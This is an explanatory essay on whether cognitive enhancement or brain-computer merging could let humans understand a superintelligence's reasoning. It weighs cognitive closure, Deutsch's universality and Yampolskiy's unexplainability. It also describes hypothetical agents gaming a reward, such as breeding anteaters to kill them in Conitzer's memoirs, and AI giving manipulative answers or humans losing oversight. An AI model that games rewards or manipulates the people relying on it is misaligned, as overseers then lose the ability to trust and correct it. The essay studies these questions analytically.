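# Whether humans could keep understanding a superintelligence's reasoning through cognitive enhancement or merging with machines

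## The question and the argument behind it

A superintelligence is an artificial system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field of thought. Nobody has built one. If somebody did, it would reach conclusions about medicine, engineering or politics that people would want to act on, and its reasoning might be too long or too strange for anyone to follow. Some writers think that people would then have to change themselves by raising their intelligence, connecting their brains to computers, or becoming partly machine.

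The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) fixed much of the vocabulary. In the passages that *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces, he means an intellect that performs far above the human level "in virtually all domains of interest". Researchers at Google DeepMind have since set a higher standard. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. That is about the output of a whole research field, which no single person today fully understands. By this standard, humans would have trouble understanding the system's work well before its reasoning became alien to them.

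Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence is made of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had made much the same distinction between speed and quality two decades earlier, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He called a mind that was merely faster "weak superhumanity". To show what it lacked, he imagined speeding up a dog's mind, and doubted that even a thousand years of "doggy living" would produce one human insight.

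A faster mind and a mind of better quality would be hard to follow for very different reasons. People wouldn't have time to retrace all of a faster mind's reasoning. Vinge imagines a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers, so one day of its thinking equals about 2,700 years of theirs. They could still retrace any part they chose, and a good summary would help. With a mind of better quality, a person might have unlimited time and still fail to understand, like the dog.

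The distinction may not last, though. Bostrom thought that any form of superintelligence could in time develop the technology for the others, so a fast but followable mind might soon build one that nobody could follow. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks found this odd. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), he argued that faster processors had not by themselves made AI any better, and that the gains had come from better theories and algorithms and from greater capacity. That may still be true of raw clock speed. But Genewein and colleagues report that capability has grown quite predictably with total computing power, at least over a limited range, so the distinction between more computation and better AI seems less sharp than Wilks made it.

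### Checking, following and understanding

"Understanding a machine's reasoning" can mean at least three things, and a fact from school arithmetic shows how they differ. The sum of consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 is always a square. For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, which is 4 × 4.

One person might establish that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² by having a computer verify a formal proof. Another might read the proof, which adds the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, to *n*² and gets *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)². That reader may follow every step and still have no idea what odd numbers have to do with squares. Someone who pictures a square of tiles can see the connection. To make the square one size larger, you lay an L-shaped border along two sides, and the border always takes the next odd number of tiles. That person can also apply the idea to a new case. A cube grows by shells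 in the same way, so shells of 1, 7, 19 and 37 blocks should add up to a cube, and their total, 64, is 4 × 4 × 4.

The person with the computer has checked the result, which means establishing that it is correct, with or without knowing why. The reader of the proof has followed the steps. Only the person with the tiles understands the result in the full sense, which means grasping why it holds well enough to apply the reason to a new case.

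People can verify a result without following or understanding it. Genewein and colleagues list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch among the products of the most expensive current AI runs. Many are in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs whether or not any human has read them. It is also easy to follow reasoning without understanding it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, notes that one could in principle convert any neural network into an enormous decision tree of "if" statements. The network would then be "human-readable not human-understandable" (Yampolskiy, 2019, *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*).

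His own idea of a perfect explanation is a proof that the decision was correct. Such a proof lets people check the decision, but perhaps does nothing more. For example, a chess machine could explain why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. A player could follow all twelve moves and be sure that the sacrifice was sound, but still have no better idea of when to give up a queen in the next game.

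### The argument in premises

Cognitive enhancement means raising a person's mental abilities by any method. Biological enhancement does so through genes, drugs or tissue. A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes them into it, or both. Merging joins a brain and an AI system so closely that part of the person's thinking runs on the machine. One proposal, *research direction be the agi you want to see in the world*, which describes itself as "highly speculative", would connect electrodes in the brain to an artificial neural network and train the network to predict and write the brain's own activity. Whole brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a particular brain as software.

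With those terms in hand, the argument goes like this:

1. People can rely on a superintelligence safely only if some of them understand its reasoning.
2. Unenhanced humans could not understand that reasoning.
3. Explanations simple enough for unenhanced humans either lose what matters or leave people to take them on trust.
4. Enhancement or merging could close the gap.
5. So people need enhancement or merging if they are to rely on a superintelligence safely.

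The first three premises do not favour enhancement on their own. If people must understand the machine but can't, and nobody can explain it to them, the obvious advice is not to build it. The argument supports enhancement only with the fourth premise and the assumption, usually unstated, that somebody will build the machine anyway.

The argument depends on the premise that people need to understand a superintelligence's reasoning to trust its answers. This holds only if nothing less, such as checking the answers or a long record of success, gives good enough grounds for trust. Yampolskiy argues that people who get used to accepting an AI's answers without explanation "would not be able to tell if it begins providing wrong or manipulative answers". That seems right for answers nobody can check, but it is much less convincing for a proof that a computer can verify or a drug that has to pass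 a trial. The premise is strongest for advice whose results arrive late or can't be undone, such as how to redesign a government.

By contrast, Leventi-Peetz, Östreich and colleagues (2021), two of them from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argue in *Scope and Sense of Explainability for AI-Systems* that discarding AI solutions because they aren't thoroughly comprehensible wastes much of what such systems can do. This shows that insisting on understanding means giving up some of AI's benefits, but not that going without it is safe.

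A further difficulty is that if only a few people understand the machine, everyone else has to trust them. But if billions of people can safely trust a few enhanced interpreters whose thoughts they cannot follow, it is unclear why they could not trust a well-tested machine on the same terms. Presumably the difference is that people know what to expect of other people, but that may stop being true when those people's minds have been rebuilt.

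The second premise holds only if at least one of three limits applies to reasoning that matters: how much a person can hold in mind at once, how long following the reasoning takes, or whether the person has the necessary concepts. The last is the most serious. Some philosophers believe in cognitive closure, meaning that a mind's make-up can prevent it from forming the concepts a certain truth requires, while the physicist David Deutsch maintains that people can understand anything that can be explained. Genewein and colleagues relay Neil Lawrence's argument that humans have to compress the world into coarse abstractions because they take in and give out information slowly. On his account, a machine that exchanges data at enormous rates has no such need, and might form very different abstractions or none. Genewein and colleagues also observe that models trained on human data do seem able to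 reason with human concepts, at least to some degree, but they leave open whether that is sufficient.

Yampolskiy gives the usual argument for the third premise. Suppose a bank's neural network uses a hundred facts about a loan applicant. An explanation that listed all hundred, along with the network's weights, would be accurate but useless. Listing only the two most important would be clear, but it would leave out the other 98, without which the decision might have been different. He concludes that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable.

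This proves less than it seems to, because his standard is an explanation that is 100 per cent accurate, and human experts do not meet that standard when they explain things to each other. The premise depends on a narrower claim, that simplification removes exactly the details that would have changed the listener's mind and that the listener has no way to find out. That will be true of some decisions. But an applicant who could ask what would happen if her income were higher, and then test the answer, would be in a better position than the example suggests.

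To close the gap, an enhancement would have to improve understanding itself, not just give people faster access to answers. It would have to improve it enough, and keep improving it as the machines advanced. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav argues that if an interface makes people twice as good at supervising an AI system, the advantage is gone once the system becomes twice as capable. The human part of a merged mind would also have to keep contributing. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) predicts that the human in such a pairing "will become a useless bottleneck" and eventually lose control even if nobody formally removes them.

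Even if all of this held, the conclusion would still require that no other arrangement gives the same safety. For instance, weaker AI systems that people do understand might be able to verify that stronger ones are safe, in which case enhancement could be useful but not necessary.

### Who has argued for it

None of the best-known proponents makes the argument in quite this form. Most of them want enhancement for other reasons.

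Vinge's 1993 essay, written for a symposium that NASA sponsored, listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. A computer might wake up, a large network might wake up together with its users, interfaces might become so intimate that "users may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent", or biology might improve the human intellect directly. He called the approach through networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification, a term he used broadly enough to include a PhD with a good workstation, who he thought could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He favored this approach because he thought it was probably easier, since "In humans, the hardest development problems have already been solved", and because it would let people take part in what was coming. His case for it did not depend on people being able to understand a machine's reasoning.

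Vinge had also hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building a mind from nothing, but he gave up that hope. One of his reviewers warned him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge suspected that a mind built from nothing might turn out kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". This passage counts against citing him for the view that people must upgrade to be safe.

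Elon Musk funded the idea through Neuralink, a company that develops brain-computer interfaces. According to niplav, Musk said the company's purpose was to aid AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the goals people intend. In a cursory search, niplav found no satisfactory, worked-out case for this approach. A commenter pointed out the most thorough one, a 37,000-word essay from 2017 by the blogger Tim Urban, but niplav could not tell from it how the merging was supposed to work. Niplav complains that the company rests on a vision with "no clearly articulated path to success".

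The sceptic niplav comes closest to the argument from understanding. A person connected to an AI system might follow its thinking as it happens and "spot undesirable thought processes". Such interfaces might also speed up interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model in terms people can use. These points are two short passages in a long list. After weighing everything, niplav valued research on such interfaces at about one and a half times the earlier estimate, which had been low compared with other work on alignment.

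*We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more sweeping argument. It holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth, seems inevitable, that humans as they are will lose control soon afterwards, and that machines so alien are unlikely to stay aligned. It adds that even if this pessimism about control or alignment is mistaken, people are not wise enough to handle the power. It concludes that "There is no good outcome (for us) without humans themselves also becoming super intelligent." This argument rests on control and wisdom, and has no premise about following a machine's reasons. A separate proposal, to enhance researchers so that they can solve alignment first, doesn't need such a premise either. The post pictures humanity after the merger as "something like the amygdala of the neo-neo-cortex". That is a strange image for anyone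 who hopes people will understand what the new cortex is thinking, because the amygdala is a small part of the brain concerned with emotion and doesn't understand the existing cortex's thoughts.

The entrepreneur Trent McConaghy calls his version bci/acc, for the acceleration of brain-computer interfaces. His slides, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, show two developments side by side, one from AI to "AI superintelligence" and the other from humans to "Human superintelligence". In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 222*), he says he doesn't expect a slowdown in AI development to work because every party would have to keep to it, and a single defector could dominate the rest. He worries that a machine a thousand times smarter than people might not consult them, just as people don't consult ants.

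The insect comparison was already familiar when McConaghy used it. In a debate preserved in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Hal Finney called it "an attractive analogy" to place a posthuman as far above people as people are above insects. If so, he argued, people would have no more hope of understanding such a being than an insect has of understanding human society. But the analogy rests on the assumption that the two gaps are of the same kind. People, unlike insects, have language and mathematics and can ask for explanations, and the second premise depends on how much these abilities help them understand.

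## Whether some reasoning is beyond every human mind

A more careful version of the insect comparison uses chimpanzees. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote that, just as a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory, there could be "aspects of reality that are beyond the capacity of our brains". The science writer John Horgan quotes this remark in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* and agrees with Rees, arguing that natural selection designed people to reproduce, not to understand black holes.

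Rees claims only that this could be so, which is hard to dispute. To conclude from the gap between chimpanzees and people that a superintelligence's reasoning would be beyond people, you have to assume that minds form a long staircase, with people one step above chimpanzees and the machine another step above people. On a rival view, there was only ever one big step, and people have already taken it. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, explain this view with calculating machines. An adding machine can only add. Its descendant, the digital computer, can run any program, and only tasks that demand infinite resources are beyond it. Perhaps other animals are like the adding machine and people are like the computer. Like Rees, Boudry and his colleagues offer their view only as a possibility.

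The usual argument that some reasoning is beyond every human mind is based on evolution. Boudry and colleagues report the psychologist Steven Pinker's version: our ancestors could spread their genes without understanding the universe, so it would have been wasteful for natural selection to give them brains that could. In reply, they imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists visiting the Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors see that humans evolved among medium-sized objects, in weak gravity and at low speeds, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time or quantum physics unless their biology changes. Humans have since developed theories of both, though their biology has hardly changed.

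So we can't infer a mind's limits from the conditions in which it evolved. But the story doesn't show that there are no limits. We can list only the cases where people succeeded, and that list leaves out any truth so far beyond everyone that nobody has noticed it.

### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn precisely defined a limit on what a mind can understand in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its "concept-forming procedures" can't extend to a grasp of it. Armadillos are closed to elementary arithmetic, and monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though electrons are real.

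A closed mind may still notice that something needs explaining. McGinn imagines a mind in which every idea is a copy of a sense impression, as David Hume thought human ideas were. Such a mind could observe that the pressure of a gas rises with its temperature and wonder why, but it would never arrive at molecules because it had never seen one. So the fact that people can ask questions that chimpanzees can't doesn't show that people can also answer them.

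McGinn's own candidate for a question closed to human minds is how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it, but argues that people cannot form the concept of that property. Introspection presents experiences but doesn't show how they depend on the brain. Studying the brain doesn't reveal the property either, because the senses present things in space, and no arrangement of things in space seems to explain why somebody feels pain. McGinn also doubts that people could infer the property the way chemists inferred molecules. He argues that people form concepts of unobservable things by extending what they observe (a molecule is roughly a very small object), and introduce such concepts only to explain their data. Since data about the brain are physical, he concludes that explaining them will only ever require more physical concepts.

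There are at least two objections to this argument. First, scientists who study consciousness have people's reports of their experiences as well as data about brains, and a theory could try to explain the two together. Second, the claim that nothing observable in the brain could help rests on McGinn's prediction that readers will fail to imagine anything that would. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that cognitive closure is an intuition, not properly an argument. That is a little harsh, since McGinn's paper contains a good deal of argument, but it fairly describes the step on which the rest depends.

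But if McGinn is right, enhancing our intelligence wouldn't help. He says in a footnote that our descendants could have frontal lobes of any size and would "still be stumped", so long as they formed their concepts of the world through perception and introspection. Complexity isn't the obstacle either, and the missing theory might be short. Kuhn, in *McGinn’s Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, reports McGinn's more recent view that consciousness is objectively simpler than language. Consciousness appeared early in evolution and needs no elaborate brain, yet people find language much easier to explain. McGinn now calls the blind spot "a bug in the human cognitive system".

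An enhancement would therefore have to supply a new way of forming concepts. McGinn's only sketch of this is a mind that thinks about brains and experiences the way people think about numbers, without starting from perception or introspection, and he suggests that this may be how to think of God's mind. No drug or implant that improves memory comes close to providing this ability. He also leaves open whether any possible mind could answer the question. If none could, a superintelligence would understand the answer no better than people do, and enhancement would have no gap to close on this question. An AI that learned its concepts from human writing might well have the same limitation.

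McGinn's thesis is also much narrower than the people who borrow it tend to need. He thinks a few problems are closed to humans, but he doesn't say that medicine, engineering or economics are, and people would mostly want a superintelligence's advice on those subjects.

### From universal computers to universal explainers

David Deutsch holds the opposite view, called explanatory universality, that people can understand anything that can be explained. He derives a version of it from the theory of computation in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019).

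Deutsch uses the word "thinking" only for processes that create explanatory knowledge. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that the only way to create such knowledge is to guess at explanations and then criticise the guesses, so a machine or an extraterrestrial would have to do the same. He also holds that all thinking is a form of computation. A computer that can perform a certain small set of elementary operations can emulate any other computer, given enough time and memory, which is why a phone can run games written for an old console with completely different circuits. If the brain has such a set of operations, it can carry out any computation that an artificial mind can. Deutsch concludes that people can think whatever an artificial mind can think, limited only by speed and memory, both of which technology can equalise. He therefore considers it a fallacy to worry that people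 would be like insects next to such a machine.

The objection to Deutsch is that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. Suppose you had the hundred million numbers that make up a small neural network for translating English into Finnish, and instructions for multiplying and adding them. Producing one word takes very roughly two operations per number, so at ten seconds per operation, without sleep, it would take you about 63 years. You would have performed every step the machine performs and arrived at a correct Finnish word, but you wouldn't know any Finnish. The philosopher John Searle used a similar story, about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, to argue that computers don't understand anything either. The objection to Deutsch requires only that the man doesn't understand Chinese, which nearly everyone accepts.

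A defender of Deutsch could answer that the brain would run the machine's thoughts as it runs its own, rather than work through them with a pencil. But emulation doesn't achieve that. When a laptop emulates an old console, the games run, but the laptop's word processor can't use them. If a brain somehow emulated a superintelligence, the emulated mind would understand the reasoning, but the brain's owner might not. People also can't load a program into their heads. They have to learn by building on the concepts they already have.

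The theory of computation shows that people with enough time and paper could carry out any computation, but not that they could grasp every concept. For that, Deutsch has to rely on his other claim, that guessing and criticism can reach any explanation. The Independent's review of his 2011 book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, summarizes his reasons. Animals have limited repertoires that their genes fix in advance, whereas human language constantly produces new concepts. That is true, but a language could produce new concepts forever and still miss some, just as the even numbers go on forever without including any odd ones.

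Deutsch thinks our ancestors had brains capable of science for hundreds of thousands of years but made almost no progress, because their cultures were so good at suppressing new ideas. If so, people can fail at something for a very long time and still be fully capable of it, and McGinn shouldn't read too much into the long history of bafflement about consciousness, which he himself calls suggestive but hardly conclusive. But this argument also makes universality very difficult to refute, since no length of failure would count against it.

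According to Scientific American, Deutsch also argues that accepting Rees's view is like going back to explaining nature by the whims of gods. McGinn has the stronger argument, because on his account a closed fact has an ordinary explanation and is odd only in that people can't understand that explanation.

A review on the website Fourmilab gives an even broader version of universality. It says people can explain everything, either by persisting with guesses and criticism or by building tools to do it, which may eventually include "our own intellectually transcendent descendents". Counting those descendants surely makes the claim easier to defend, but it then no longer implies that people as they are now will understand anything.

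If Deutsch is right, enhancement would only have to add memory and speed, not a new kind of concept. Some of that memory and speed could come from tools outside the brain, since he counts writing and tallying as early cases of technology-assisted thought. He says technology can close the gap in memory and speed, but he doesn't say this will happen by itself or on time.

### Having a theory without a feel for it

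Boudry and colleagues think that talk of closure confuses two different failures. The first is a lack of representational access to something, meaning an accurate theory of it. The second is a lack of imaginative understanding, an immediate and intuitive grasp of what the theory describes. Mathematicians have representational access to the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. They can work out that it has 16 corners and 32 edges, and can describe its symmetries and its shadows in three dimensions. But they probably lack imaginative understanding of it, because they can't picture it as everybody can picture a cube. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological closure does not entail cognitive closure*, had already accused McGinn of inferring the first failure from the second. He concludes that people can never have the correct theory of minds and brains because their heads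 spin when they think about the subject.

The kind of understanding that lets somebody apply a reason to a new case lies somewhere between the two, as quantum mechanics shows. Boudry and colleagues describe a beginner who has to trust the mathematics and calculate carefully to get even trivial results. An expert often knows what sort of answer to expect before calculating in detail, and senses when a conclusion is wrong without always being able to say how. The expert can apply the theory to a new problem, and so understands a good deal, even without a satisfying picture of what an electron is doing. The physicist Richard Feynman was extremely good at applying the theory, so he can't have meant that nobody has this kind of understanding when he said that nobody understands quantum mechanics.

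People on every side of the argument cite quantum mechanics. Horgan takes it as proof that science is hitting cognitive limits, since physicists accept it because it works, not because it makes sense. McGinn, though the leading believer in cognitive closure, suggests that its more arcane parts may lie "just within the bounds of human intelligibility". Deutsch thinks it makes perfect sense once you accept many worlds, a minority interpretation in which a particle takes every path open to it, each in a different universe. People who can't agree on whether physicists understand a century-old theory are unlikely to agree on whether anybody understands a superintelligence, unless they first settle what counts as understanding.

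Boudry and colleagues also object that believers in closure consider only a single brain working without tools or other people. No scientist could model the climate in their head, but scientists can model it with mathematics and computers. Probably no single person understands every detail behind the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson particle, but Boudry and colleagues say that the scientific community does. Even someone who doubts that a notebook is literally part of its owner's mind can accept that it lets the owner think further.

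New concepts can come from old ones too. Isaac Newton explained how a planet stays in orbit by imagining a cannonball fired from a very high mountain. Two centuries later, Ernest Rutherford explained the atom by comparing it to the solar system, which had been hard to imagine when astronomers first proposed it. The comparison was wrong in important ways, but physics students still learn it before learning where it fails. Chains like this are the best reason to think that people might understand a concept far from everyday experience, if somebody can find the steps in between.

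For these reasons Boudry and colleagues expect any limit on human understanding to be gradual, with each advance taking more effort than the last but no point at which progress becomes impossible. They add that anyone who declares a problem beyond human understanding would have to show that no combination of colleagues, tools and metaphors, including tools and metaphors not yet invented, could bring people any closer to a solution.

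It is reasonable to demand proof from McGinn, who claims that humans can never understand some things. The demand is less reasonable when the question is whether to rely on a superintelligence. Someone who plans to follow its advice because people will be able to understand it needs some positive reason to think they will, and the lack of proof that they can't isn't one. Even if people could eventually understand the advice, taking three hundred years to do so wouldn't help anyone who needs an answer this year.

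Spreading understanding over a group can also leave mistakes unnoticed. If a thousand specialists each understand one part of a machine's plan for reorganising an economy, but nobody understands how the parts affect each other, they would all miss a mistake in how the parts fit together. Computers help people understand something only if people have some understanding of what the computers are doing. Scientists wrote the equations in a climate model, but nobody wrote the reasoning of a neural network, so using one network to explain another may just give people a second thing to understand.

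On this middle view, enhancing the brain would be one aid among many. It could let people follow an argument further before the effort became too great, by adding memory, speed and perhaps a better ability to picture strange spaces. But better notation, teaching and metaphors are alternatives that cost much less and don't require surgery.

### Complete understanding of a complete explanation

Yampolskiy claims to have established incomprehensibility, which he defines as the impossibility, for any human, of "completely understanding any 100% - accurate explanation" of certain decisions that an intelligent system makes. This definition depends heavily on the words "completely" and "100%". It leaves open whether humans could partly understand such an explanation, or completely understand a less accurate one.

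One of Yampolskiy's arguments is about size. A human mind has a finite number of possible states. Some possible minds have far more, so a human mind can't contain a separate state for each of theirs, and he concludes that it can never fully understand them. The same reasoning would imply that no meteorologist understands thunderstorms, because a thunderstorm has more possible states than a human mind. It would also imply that a superintelligence couldn't fully understand itself, since it would need room for a complete copy of itself and more room to do the understanding.

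Another argument comes from data compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings (1 + 2 + 4, counting the empty one), so at least one of the eight can't have its own shorter code. In general, there are 2^*N* strings of length *N* and only 2^*N* − 1 shorter ones, so at every length some string has no shorter exact description. Yampolskiy treats a decision, together with the model and data behind it, as one very long string, and infers that some decisions have no explanation that is both exact and shorter than that string.

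The mathematics is right, but the strings that resist compression are the ones without any pattern, and a machine that makes good decisions presumably does so because it has found patterns. A full record of adding up the first million odd numbers would run to a million lines, but one sentence can explain why the total is a square: each odd number of tiles fits around two sides of the previous square to make the next one. An explanation can leave out nearly all of the record and keep the reason. Some decisions may depend on thousands of small influences with no pattern connecting them. The explanation is then a very long list, and the machine has no deeper reason that it is failing to convey.

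Yampolskiy also appeals to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If decisions are like conjectures and explanations are like proofs, some decisions have no explanation. But if people can't prove a statement from a set of axioms, a machine can't prove it from those axioms either, so the theorem doesn't show that the machine has reasons people can't follow.

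His argument from intelligence tests is weaker. He predicts that concepts requiring an IQ above 250 would be out of human reach because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ measures where a person stands relative to other people, not which ideas a patient person could learn with a good teacher. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, and nobody scores that high because there aren't nearly enough people for anyone to be that unusual.

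The remaining issue is practical and concerns memory and time. Yampolskiy compares a machine that can hold a trillion items in short-term memory with a person who can hold about seven, and says the machine would seem to the person to have infinite capacity. He likens people to simple automata, which can't recognise some patterns that more powerful machines can. But he concedes that, given infinite time, people would belong in the same class as the machines, which is almost exactly what Deutsch says. Both think speed and memory make the difference, though they disagree about whether to be alarmed.

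Yampolskiy admits that human reasoning falls short of his standard. People can't explain how they recognise a face. In experiments, patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated often made up explanations for what they had just done. He takes this as support for a result that affects "all sufficiently complex intelligences". It does support that result, but it also makes the result less useful as a warning about AI, because courts and hospitals rely every day on people who can't give a completely accurate account of their own decisions. They manage with partial explanations that others can question and a record of how earlier decisions turned out.

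If Yampolskiy's practical point is right, an enhancement should add memory and speed. If his strict standard is right, no enhancement would be enough, because an enhanced person would also be too complex to explain all of their own decisions accurately. Everyone else would then be unable to fully understand either the enhanced person or the superintelligence.

### If people are the ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford) considers what would happen if people really did lack the concepts. He asks how they could sensibly instruct a superintelligence that had options they "could not have dreamed of". He points out that no human can give an example of such an option, so he instead imagines that ants had somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, and writes seven short memoirs by those humans.

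In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. When a disease arrives, the humans watch the colonies collapse and carry on working, because they have never studied anything except their tasks. In the second, they have more freedom and a reward for killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them next to the colonies and spear them. The ants couldn't have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they have no concept of an anteater farm.

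In three of the memoirs, humans understand the disease, which is caused by a fungus. Some of them keep to their traditional tasks anyway. Others are allowed only to inform the ants. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but "Explaining infectious disease to the ants was simply impossible". A third group is allowed to act, but only in ways that ants would recognise, so they steer infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal. In each case, the ants die of a disease that humans could have cured.

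The last two memoirs remove most of the restrictions. In one, humans fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect the ants but leave the anthill untouched because it is sacred. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics, and decides they would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what ants would want from a spaceship.

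The fourth memoir, which bears most directly on understanding, describes a superintelligence that only explains things, honestly and in simple terms, and still fails because its listeners lack the concepts to take the explanations in. In the fifth, allowing only actions that people can understand rules out the best ones. Both describe what would follow if the gap were that wide, but neither gives any reason to think that it is. Conitzer built the ants' incomprehension into the story, and he admits that the analogy is broken in several respects. Ants have never learned anything from a human explanation, but chess grandmasters have learned ideas from machines that play better than they do.

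Conitzer considers whether the gap might be smaller. He finds it implausible that human intelligence is already close to the ceiling, given how recently humans appeared. He has more sympathy for the idea that language, culture and some help from AI could extend human understanding a long way. But that would be enough only if nothing significant is fundamentally beyond what people can learn, and he isn't sure "how we could be at all confident about that". He mentions quantum physics as some evidence that such limits exist, because a century of work has brought little progress towards an intuitive grasp of it. However, this is evidence only about intuitive understanding, and physicists have done a great deal without it.

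Throughout the chapter, Conitzer makes a "no cyborgs and no biohacking" assumption. Humans, like the ants in the story, stay physically much as they are and may use AI only as something to talk to. The chapter is therefore hard to cite for or against enhancement, because Conitzer is pessimistic about unenhanced people and doesn't discuss whether enhancement would work.

The story suggests that enhancement would have to supply new concepts. To deal with the fungus, the ants would need the concept of a living thing too small to see, then the concept of an infection, and probably a language to express both. Better memories or faster reactions wouldn't help them. Conitzer observes that to comprehend what the humans were offering, the ants "would have to be different from what they are". An ant changed in this way could tell the Council what it wanted, but its wants might no longer match those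 of the other ants.

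## How memory, time and length limit what people can follow

Yampolskiy and Deutsch both think that memory and speed separate people from a much more capable machine. Psychologists have measured both in people, and the measurements hold whether or not some concepts are beyond the human mind. Memory limits how much a person can consider at once, and speed limits how much they can work through in the time they have. A person may also lack the concepts needed to understand the reasoning. An enhancement could ease one of these three limits and leave the others unchanged. For example, someone who read twice as fast with an ordinary memory might just lose track sooner.

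### How much fits in mind at once

The best-known estimate of short-term memory capacity is seven items, from George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Nelson Cowan reviewed the evidence in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) and concluded that Miller had meant seven mainly as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. Cowan put the limit at about four chunks, based on many kinds of experiment. A chunk is anything a person treats as a single unit, however much it contains. Most people can't hold twelve unrelated digits in short-term memory, but 911 007 101 123, an example from *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, is only four chunks to someone who recognises each group.

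People usually get around the limit by repeating items to themselves or combining them, so researchers must prevent both to measure it. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan stopped people from rehearsing silently. Participants recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair, so they remembered twice as many words with pairs. The number varies with the material, from about eight for digits to one or two for shaded cubes, and psychologists still disagree about how to define the resource that runs out. But whether people can hold three items or eight hardly matters if a machine's reasoning depends on thousands at once.

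Understanding also requires seeing how several things affect each other. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, measure the difficulty of a problem by how many variables a person has to consider together. Your choice of restaurant might depend on how much money you have. The importance of the occasion might matter too, but more when you have plenty of money than when you have little. Hunger might make you spend more, but only if you aren't really poor. Each factor changes the effect of the others, so you can't consider them separately. Including the choice of restaurant, there are four variables, roughly as many as Halford and his colleagues think people can relate at once.

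Graeme Halford later tested the limit with another team in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). Each problem showed a bar graph of made-up data and an incomplete description, which participants had to complete correctly. The participants were 30 academics who were used to interpreting this kind of data. A graph of a two-way interaction might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. A third variable, such as icing, could alter the difference between carrot and chocolate, and a fourth could alter the effect of icing. To keep harder problems from simply being longer, the researchers made the amount of text and the number of bars as equal as they could, for instance by comparing two separate two-way problems with one three-way problem.

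*How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) reports that participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones. With five-way interactions, they did no better than chance. Their confidence also fell, and their remarks included "I just lost track."

This is a single small experiment, but it fits what experienced people had earlier reported about themselves. When researchers asked 30 academics and graduate students for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence, ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way. The experiment measured what people can take in at once when the design keeps them from breaking the problem up, and people don't normally have to work like that. So it doesn't follow that if the world had five dimensions, "we would not be able to understand it", as Halford said in the University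 of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). Anyone can work out that a five-dimensional cube has 32 corners by counting the strings of five zeros and ones.

His practical warning is more convincing. An overloaded worker may give up, or may "revert to a simplified version of the task" and make the wrong decision. In their 1998 paper, Halford and his colleagues compare this to running an experiment with three factors and analysing only two at a time. Most of the conclusions would be right, and they would miss only how all three factors interact. The participants in the 2005 experiment knew when they were lost, but someone who simplified a superintelligence's reasoning in this way could feel that they had understood it.

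### How chunks and notation help

One way people think about things with more than four parts is to turn several related variables into a single concept. Velocity is distance divided by time, so it relates three variables, but a driver can treat it as one number on a dial. A student who has learned to do that can define acceleration as change in velocity over time, treat acceleration as a single concept too, and then define force as mass times acceleration. The student never has to relate more than four variables at once, although force depends on many.

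The drawback of a chunk is that it hides its parts. The dial doesn't show that velocity quadruples if you cover twice the distance in half the time. To work that out, you have to go back to the three variables. Chunks also take time to learn, because a person needs repeated experience of the same parts going together. So people who seem to lack capacity often lack the right concepts, and they can't be given those quickly.

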